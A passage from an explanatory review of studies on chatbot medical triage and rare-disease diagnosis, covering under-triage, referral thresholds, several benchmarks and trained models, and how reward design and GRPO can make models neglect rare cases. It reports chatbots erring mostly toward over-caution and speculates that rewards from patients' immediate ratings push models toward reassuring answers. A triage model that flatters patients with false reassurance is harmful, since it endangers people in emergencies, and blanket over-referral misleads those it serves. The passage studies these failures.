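Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that ChatGPT Health's suicide helpline banner was unreliable. It appeared in only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts. For one patient who had considered an overdose, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, and in none when the message included normal laboratory results. Because the banner is a feature of the platform, these failures provide little evidence about the model's training.

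A larger test in spring 2026 found a very different pattern of errors. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes, a quarter of them emergencies. GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot received one long message with all the facts it needed and chose one of four levels of urgency.

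The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 15.9). Among cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians rated as emergencies, the rate was 8.1 per cent. Accuracy was 94 per cent for emergencies, 52 per cent for urgent cases, 20 per cent for intermediate ones and 46 per cent for routine ones. Of all the errors, 97 per cent were too cautious. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, had done badly on emergencies and well in the middle of the range.

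All 23 missed emergencies came with high stated confidence, but so did 95.6 per cent of all the chatbots' answers, which made the rating nearly useless as a warning. ChatGPT Health's confidence was no better as a guide, averaging 79 per cent when it was right and 76 per cent when it was wrong.

In the missed cases, the chatbots' responses often described severe deterioration but noted the absence of active suicidal intent or current violence. ChatGPT Health's reasoning was similar for the asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences. In both tests, the missed emergencies often lacked one of the usual warning signs, as one would expect from tail neglect. But the vignettes explicitly stated the relevant facts, so they may be easier to triage than messages written by people in a crisis.

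### Newer models and other products

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, July 2026), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, is the best retest. It used the same vignettes to test newer models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5. In the main comparison, the models other than GPT-5-mini identified 94 to 100 per cent of the emergencies. These models also sent 12 to 28 per cent of the other patients to the emergency department, compared with about 10 per cent for ChatGPT Health.

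OpenEvidence, a medical literature search tool for doctors, also did better on the full set of 960 prompts. *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that it under-triaged 12.5 per cent of emergencies, all in vignettes without measurements. The remark from family or friends had no detectable effect. OpenEvidence over-triaged 68 per cent of the patients who could stay at home, slightly more than ChatGPT Health, and sometimes declined to choose a level. Two of the researchers had also worked on the original study.

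Breathing problems remain difficult for some recent models. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged high-risk respiratory cases in 8 per cent of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16 per cent and Grok 4.1 in 22 per cent, with 50 responses from each model. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found that six models generally recognised emergencies well and more often confused routine appointments with care at home. Half of its vignettes were emergencies, so a model that always recommended emergency care would have scored 50 per cent.

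None of these is a retest of ChatGPT Health itself. Yamin and colleagues note that the version Ramaswamy and colleagues studied is no longer publicly available and that OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

### Recognising an emergency and acting on it

A chatbot can miss an emergency because it thinks one is unlikely, or because it requires too much certainty before sending anyone to hospital. Suppose that missing an emergency is R times as costly as a needless referral, and that the chance of an emergency is p. Keeping the patient at home has an expected cost of pR, and referring them has an expected cost of 1 − p. Referral is therefore better when

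p > 1 / (1 + R)

If the two errors are equally serious, the threshold is 50 per cent. It falls to 17 per cent if a missed emergency is five times as serious as the other error, and to 9 per cent if it is ten times as serious. In the example of 1,000 consultations, R was about 3.3, which put the threshold at 23 per cent. Emergencies made up 20 per cent of referred patients, just below that threshold.

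Yamin and colleagues asked the models for the probability of an emergency and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. All the models ranked the cases well, assigning an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency in 95 to 99 per cent of pairs. With borderline cases counted as emergencies, the range was 88 to 94 per cent. The first range again depends on the two emergency scenarios, so it is weak evidence that the models would recognise other emergencies.

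ChatGPT Health behaved as though avoiding needless referrals mattered more than catching emergencies. When Yamin and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50 per cent, with no increase in needless referrals. But a high threshold for referral does not fully explain the missed emergencies. At the same low rate of needless referrals, using GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did.

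Such instructions work better on some models than on others. Claude Fable 5 moved in the requested direction but not far enough, and some smaller models hardly responded unless they could reason first. Without instructions about which trade-off to make, the models' priorities varied widely, so a hospital or company that gives none accepts whatever trade-off the model happens to make.

### What caused the errors at the extremes?

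One peer reviewer suggested that the errors at the extremes occur because such cases are rare in the training data. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that this was possible and added it to their discussion, but did not test it. A simple lack of knowledge does not explain the errors well, since ChatGPT Health handled four textbook emergencies perfectly and often named the danger in the cases it missed. Less obvious forms of an emergency may still be rare in training data, even if the illness itself is well covered.

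A model could also be well calibrated for everyday questions but underestimate the risk in a test where emergencies are more common. Suppose a set of symptoms is 20 times as common in emergencies as in other cases. If 1 per cent of the model's training cases were emergencies, the symptoms would raise the probability of an emergency to about 17 per cent. In the main analysis by Yamin and colleagues, where 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies, the same symptoms would imply a probability of 71 per cent. Even 17 per cent would be too high to justify sending the patient home if missing an emergency is ten times as harmful as a needless referral.

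Outcome feedback could make chatbots more or less cautious. Patients who rate advice immediately may prefer reassurance, while a developer worried about harm may reward caution. Weilnhammer and colleagues speculate that safety training, or training data full of stories about worsening mental health, might explain why the chatbots they tested were so cautious. None of the triage studies compares models before and after outcome feedback, so they provide no direct evidence that it causes or prevents under-triage.

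The answer format changes the measured rate, but it cannot account for all of ChatGPT Health's errors, because OpenEvidence received the same prompts and missed about a quarter as many emergencies. The difference could come from the underlying model, the product's instructions or its access to medical literature.

An ordinary tendency to choose middle options could also contribute. Suppose a model assigns a 45 per cent probability to the emergency department being the right answer, 35 per cent to a doctor within 48 hours, and 20 per cent to a doctor within weeks. The emergency department is the most likely answer, but the middle option has a smaller average error, at 0.65 levels compared with 0.75. A model that minimises its average error will therefore choose the middle option. This tendency is not universal, since the 15 psychiatric chatbots were weakest at an intermediate level.

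The evidence best supports two explanations: a referral threshold that was too high and a test format that could not represent same-day advice. Neither explains how ChatGPT Health came to have its threshold, which could as plausibly come from its hidden instructions as from its training.

### A comparison that could separate the causes

A model family with published training stages, such as Olmo 3, would allow a much better test. Researchers could give the same cases to the base model and to the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At each stage they would ask for the probability of an emergency and, separately, for a recommendation, once as a letter and once in free text. The results should differ depending on which explanation is correct.

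| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training data | The base model already gives less obvious emergencies a low probability, and later stages change little |
| Outcome feedback | Probabilities stay about the same, but referrals fall after preference training or reinforcement learning |
| Answer format | At every stage, letters and free text lead to different advice for the same case |
| Pull towards the middle | Adding a more urgent option, such as calling an ambulance, makes the models choose the emergency department more often |

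To reliably detect a fall in accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, researchers would need up to about 200 different emergency scenarios instead of two, with textbook and less obvious versions of each illness. They should match these with harmless cases that begin with the same complaint, because otherwise a model that sends everyone to hospital would get a perfect score. They would also have to find a prompt format that a base model can follow.

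Published stages would still leave two problems. The SFT examples may come from models already trained on outcome feedback, and Olmo 3's preference data, mostly generated by other models, is weak evidence of what training on patients' approval would do. To test the effect of patients' approval, researchers could repeat the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues with simulated patients. They would train one copy of an SFT model on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the illness has run its course. If only the first copy became slower to refer less obvious emergencies, immediate approval would be the likely cause.

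## Diagnosing rare diseases

Doctors learn to suspect common illnesses before rare ones, and they are usually right to. A chatbot that attributes a headache to tension rather than a brain tumour is not neglecting a rare case, because almost no one with a headache has a tumour. Favouring common diagnoses is a fault only when the patient's details suggest a rarer illness, or when missing one would be harmful enough to justify considering it.

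### The likeliest diagnosis and the best advice

Suppose a disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and that a certain blood result appears in 90 per cent of people who have it and 5 per cent of people who do not. In a population of a million, 100 people have the disease and 90 of them show the result, but so do 49,995 of the others. The chance that someone with the result has the disease is therefore

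90 / (90 + 49,995) ≈ 0.18 per cent

The result makes the disease 18 times as likely as before, yet ranking it first would still be an error.

Suppose we assign a loss of 10,000 units to missing the disease and 10 to a decisive test. Skipping the test has an expected loss of 0.0018 × 10,000, or 18 units, so the test is worth ordering. Testing everyone would not be worthwhile, because before the blood result the expected loss from a miss is only 1 unit. If the disease were half as common, the test would not be worthwhile even after the result, because skipping it would have an expected loss of 9 units, less than the test's 10. The best reply to this patient names a common cause as the most likely explanation but still recommends the test.

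The probabilities of rare diseases can also add up. If 100 diseases, each as rare as this one, produced the same blood result equally often, the patient would have only a 0.15 per cent chance of having each disease, but about a 15 per cent chance of having one of them. A doctor could then reasonably suspect a rare disease without suspecting any particular one.

A grader that checks only the first diagnosis rewards the common answer in all these cases. Grading a list of five or ten leaves room for rarer diseases, but the best-scoring list still contains the most probable diseases, which may not be the most harmful to miss. Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, tested 21 general-purpose models on 29 published cases. The models were good at naming the final diagnosis, but each failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80 per cent of the time.

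### Rare diseases in hospital notes

Many tests of rare-disease diagnosis use published case studies, in which a doctor has already picked out the relevant details. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead draws its cases from ordinary hospital notes. The team used a language model to search the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large database of hospital records, and it found mentions of rare diseases for 223 of them. Four medical students checked these mentions against the criteria of Orphanet, a European database of rare diseases. The team kept 145 patients with diseases that at least three students had confirmed.

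Software also extracted each patient's symptoms and other findings, about 128 per patient. Five open models received these lists and ranked the ten most likely rare diseases. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first in 20 per cent of cases and in the top ten in 40 per cent. OpenBioLLM, a Llama model with extra biomedical training, did so in 9 and 26 per cent.

The top-ten scores were about 35 percentage points lower than those in an earlier study. Eiz AlDin and colleagues note that patients in the usual benchmarks have far fewer findings, sometimes a tenth as many, so there is less to sort through. The earlier study also identified rare diseases by ICD codes, the standard codes for hospital diagnoses. More than half of Orphanet's diseases have no direct equivalent among these codes, so a benchmark built on them leaves out many rare diseases.

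The models did best on patients whose findings closely matched the documented description of their disease. Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that missing information does not explain most of the failures, because nearly every patient had at least one finding that fitted the right disease. This is weak evidence because, by their own count, a single finding can fit more than 1,000 diseases. Some patients may also have had their rare disease for years and come to hospital for something else, which would make many of the 128 findings irrelevant.

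MIMIC-RD shows that these models were poor at telling rare diseases apart. Its prompt asked only for rare diseases, so it does not test whether the models prefer common ones.

### Do models fix on common conditions?

In *Shared Nature, Unique Nurture*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make that stronger claim: standard models have a conservative bias, "fixating on common conditions to minimize immediate error". They connect this bias with mode collapse. Their system, PRISM, is meant to counter it without retraining. It runs web searches from several starting keywords, builds a graph linking the results to the patient's findings, and adds the graph to the prompt. In another version, the model plays five specialists, including a geneticist and a metabolic specialist, whose suggestions guide the searches.

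They tested PRISM with GPT-4o mini on 50 cases from RareBench, a benchmark of rare diseases.

| Method | Right disease first | Right disease in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| With search results added | 14.0% | 28.0% |
| PRISM with keyword searches | 16.7% | 39.2% |
| PRISM with simulated specialists | 22.0% | 52.0% |

Widening the search recovered rare diagnoses only when something organised the results. With simulated specialists, the number of patients whose disease appeared on the list rose from 16 to 26. When the right disease appeared, its average position fell from 1.5 to 2.9, so many of the recovered diagnoses were well down the list. Simulating specialists also gave the model several extra attempts at each case, which may account for part of the gain.

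The evidence for a fixation on common conditions is much weaker. In one example, GPT-4o mini missed glutaric acidemia type I in an infant with a large head, abnormal movements and glutaric acid in the urine. Tu and colleagues describe the model's answers as common syndromes. Autism is common, but the answers also included Cowden syndrome and Aarskog–Scott syndrome, which are rare. The model had chosen the wrong rare diseases, much as the models in MIMIC-RD did. Because all 50 patients had a rare disease, the test also could not show whether PRISM would suggest rare diseases to patients with ordinary illnesses.

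### Training on thousands of rare diseases

In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead built a model, RaDaR, by further training a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones.

To make a synthetic case, a program drew findings from Orphanet's description of a disease, with frequent findings more likely to appear. It made some findings vaguer and replaced a few with findings from similar diseases. GPT-4o wrote a case history from the resulting list without being given the disease's name, then received the name and corrected any mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 generated reasoning for all the cases, with a second try if its first diagnosis was wrong. RaDaR was then trained to reproduce that reasoning through SFT.

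The second stage trained the model on outcome feedback. The model attempted each selected case four times, and DPO trained it on 14,250 pairs of attempts at the same case, one that reached the right diagnosis and one that did not. Chen and colleagues allowed at most three pairs per disease, so a disease with hundreds of published cases counted no more than one with a handful. This removes much of the usual advantage of frequent cases. But a disease that the model never diagnosed correctly could not contribute any pairs.

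The main test used 12,938 new cases of 3,727 diseases. RaDaR listed the right disease among its top five in 42.5 per cent of cases before any diagnostic tests, and in 70.3 per cent once the decisive evidence was available. Before diagnostic tests, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b reached 38.4 per cent and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 reached 35.5 per cent. RaDaR led the second-best model by 1.1 percentage points for diseases that affect 1 to 5 people in 10,000, and by 6.9 points for the rarest diseases.

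Chen and colleagues do not give separate scores after SFT and after DPO, so the contribution of outcome feedback is unknown. In their tests on a smaller model, adding synthetic cases to the real ones raised accuracy by 7.3 points on diseases with no real cases in training. The smaller model scored 39.1 per cent when trained only on synthetic cases and 37.6 per cent when trained only on real ones. Covering a disease in training evidently mattered a great deal, even when all the examples were synthetic.

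RaDaR also worked on patient records from four hospitals, where its top-five scores ranged from 48 to 84 per cent, though one hospital supplied records for only 27 patients. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, its score fell from 67 to 35 per cent when it received a list of findings instead of the full record. MIMIC-RD used such lists, which may help explain the low scores on that benchmark.

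In 61 per cent of cases in a further test on 113 patients, RaDaR named the eventual diagnosis at least one visit before doctors first recorded suspecting it. The comparison favours RaDaR because it could list ten diseases at every visit, while doctors got credit for considering a disease only if they wrote it down or ordered a specific test for it.

### A trial with physicians

Chen and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 84 physicians, of whom 76 finished. Each physician diagnosed five rare-disease cases unaided and then tried again, either with an internet search alone or with a search and RaDaR. The two groups' unaided accuracy was similar, at 11.5 and 13.3 per cent. Accuracy rose to 28.0 per cent with search alone and to 49.4 per cent with search and RaDaR, a difference of 21.4 points (95 per cent confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). RaDaR did not slow the physicians down.

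RaDaR made physicians more confident when they were wrong. They reported high confidence in 66 per cent of wrong diagnoses with RaDaR and 27 per cent without it. Although the RaDaR group made fewer mistakes, confident mistakes rose from about 20 to 33 in every 100 cases. This added confidence could cancel some of the benefit, because a doctor who is wrong but unsure may order another test.

The control group could not use any language model, so the trial does not show that physicians need a specialised one. Every case was a rare disease, which gives an advantage to a tool that always suggests rare diseases.

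### Reinforcement learning on rare cases

In *RareDxR1*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the stage-by-stage comparison that the RaDaR study lacks. They first trained two 14-billion-parameter models, one from DeepSeek and one from the Qwen family, by SFT on facts about rare diseases and 138,091 examples of diagnostic reasoning. When the teacher model made a wrong diagnosis, they had it correct the error using retrieved facts and other models' outputs.

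The next stage was reinforcement learning with DAPO, an algorithm related to GRPO. The paper does not give the reward formula, but the reward was probably based on a program it describes, which accepts a diagnosis if it matches the correct disease or a known synonym. Without synonyms, a grader would mark some correct answers wrong, especially for diseases with several names.

Jiang and colleagues also ordered the training by difficulty. The model first suggested possible diseases or worked with extra cues, and only later had to give a final diagnosis. This makes the model more likely to earn a reward early in training on diseases it would otherwise almost never get right. The researchers left out cases the model already solved every time.

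The table shows how often the DeepSeek version included the right disease in its top ten, on 1,025 test cases.

| Training | Right disease in top ten |
|---|---|
| None | 42.15% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 52.10% |
| SFT only | 62.15% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 65.56% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning in order of difficulty | 69.27% |

SFT made the largest difference, but reinforcement learning helped wherever the team added it. These gains are compatible with the mathematics experiments in which reinforcement learning reduced coverage over many attempts, because the ten diseases here come from a single reply. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether repeated replies became more alike.

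They also grouped the results by how many training cases each disease had, and compared the Qwen version with DeepSeek-R1.

| Training cases for the disease | Test cases | DeepSeek-R1, top ten | RareDxR1, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 28.9% | 50.0% |
| 1 to 18 | 544 | 56.6% | 67.5% |
| 19 or more | 429 | 65.7% | 88.3% |

RareDxR1 did better than the comparison model even on diseases absent from its training cases, though that group is small and RareDxR1 may have learned facts about those diseases in the first part of SFT. Its lead was twice as large on the diseases with the most training cases as on those with 1 to 18, so the more frequent of these rare diseases seem to have benefited more. Because the comparison is with a different model, it does not measure exactly how much each group gained from training.

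### False alarms

Neither study measured how often its model suggests a rare disease to someone who does not have one. The RaDaR study also has no test on common diseases. Jiang and colleagues included one, DiagnosisArena, on which the DeepSeek version improved from 27.8 to 35.7 per cent after training on rare diseases. But the model got nearly two-thirds of those cases wrong, and the paper does not report how many of the wrong answers were rare diseases.

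*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from a different team, did measure false alarms. The team assembled 157,525 cases, 27 per cent of them rare diseases, and trained a model to flag patients who might have a rare disease, using only what a doctor knows at the first visit. The model flagged 77.8 per cent of the patients with rare diseases and wrongly flagged 6.5 per cent of the others. About 82 per cent of its flags were correct.

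That last figure would be much lower in an ordinary clinic. If 5 per cent of patients had a rare disease, which is within the range the paper gives for the general population, 50 of every 1,000 patients would have one. The model would flag 39 of those 50 and 62 of the other 950, so only about 39 per cent of its flags would be correct. This might be acceptable if a flag led to a cheap test, but not if it led to an invasive one.

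The real error rates could also differ. The cases came from published reports and hospital records, which are written in different styles. If most of the rare diseases came from the reports, the model could have learned to recognise the reports' style as well as the illness.

### General-purpose models on hard cases

General-purpose models can diagnose rare diseases well without specialised training. In the RareLens study, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57 per cent of 8,567 cases using information from the first visit, and in 81 per cent once test results were available. RareLens, which combines the reasoning of many models, scored 65.5 and 88.4 per cent. Many of the cases came from published reports that may have been in GPT-5's training data.

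One system's scores can vary greatly between tests. In *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*, Zhao (2026) reports that DeepRare, a system of language-model agents, ranked the right disease first in 57 per cent of cases on average when it worked from coded findings. When the RaDaR team ran DeepRare on the Peking Union records, it ranked the right disease in its top five in only about 32 per cent of cases, although the team had to leave out some of its components.

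Cases that specialists have failed to solve are a harder test, and their answers are less likely to be in the training data. According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025), language models had diagnostic rates of 13.3 and 10.0 per cent for patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, compared with 5.6 per cent for earlier clinical review.

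OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a more recent study that used the company's o3 Deep Research model, which searches the literature, on 376 unsolved genetic cases. The model received each patient's findings and a filtered table of genetic variants, then proposed an explanation for experts to check. Its proposals led to 18 confirmed diagnoses, or 4.8 per cent of the cases. Seven of these had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records the team reviewed.

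In one case, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings and the patient's symptoms that a piece of chromosome 22 was missing, although the data did not list the deletion. Further sequencing confirmed it. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-trained models can only give common answers. But the researchers did not measure how much time experts spent on false leads or test OpenAI's newer models.

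### Which cases the reward covers

RareDxR1 improved under outcome feedback, so such feedback does not always make a model neglect rare diagnoses. The conditions were favourable, because every training case involved a rare disease and the grader had the correct diagnosis. When a chatbot is trained on ordinary conversations, few of them involve rare diseases, and a user who rates a reply may not know the diagnosis.

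Training only on rare cases has the opposite danger. Suppose half the patients in a training set had the disease from the first example. A patient in that set with the blood result would have a 95 per cent chance of having the disease, compared with 0.18 per cent in the general population. A model that learned the higher figure would needlessly alarm almost everyone with the result. Adding ordinary patients in realistic proportions would correct the probability, but the disease would again be very rare in training.

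The reward could instead include a penalty of 10 for ordering the test and 10,000 for missing the disease. Testing patients who have the blood result then gives a higher average reward than not testing them, even without the extra weight that CVaR training gives to the worst outcomes.

GRPO can still undo this because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose the model writes eight replies to each patient, and half of them order the test. If the patient doesn't have the disease, the test wastes 10 units, and the replies that order it get an advantage of −1. If the patient has the disease, the test saves 9,990 units, but the division shrinks the advantage to +1. For every patient with the disease, about 556 without it have the same blood result, and the model can't tell them apart. It would therefore learn not to order the test, even though the reward penalized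 missing the disease by the right amount. Leaving out the division would preserve the difference in stakes.
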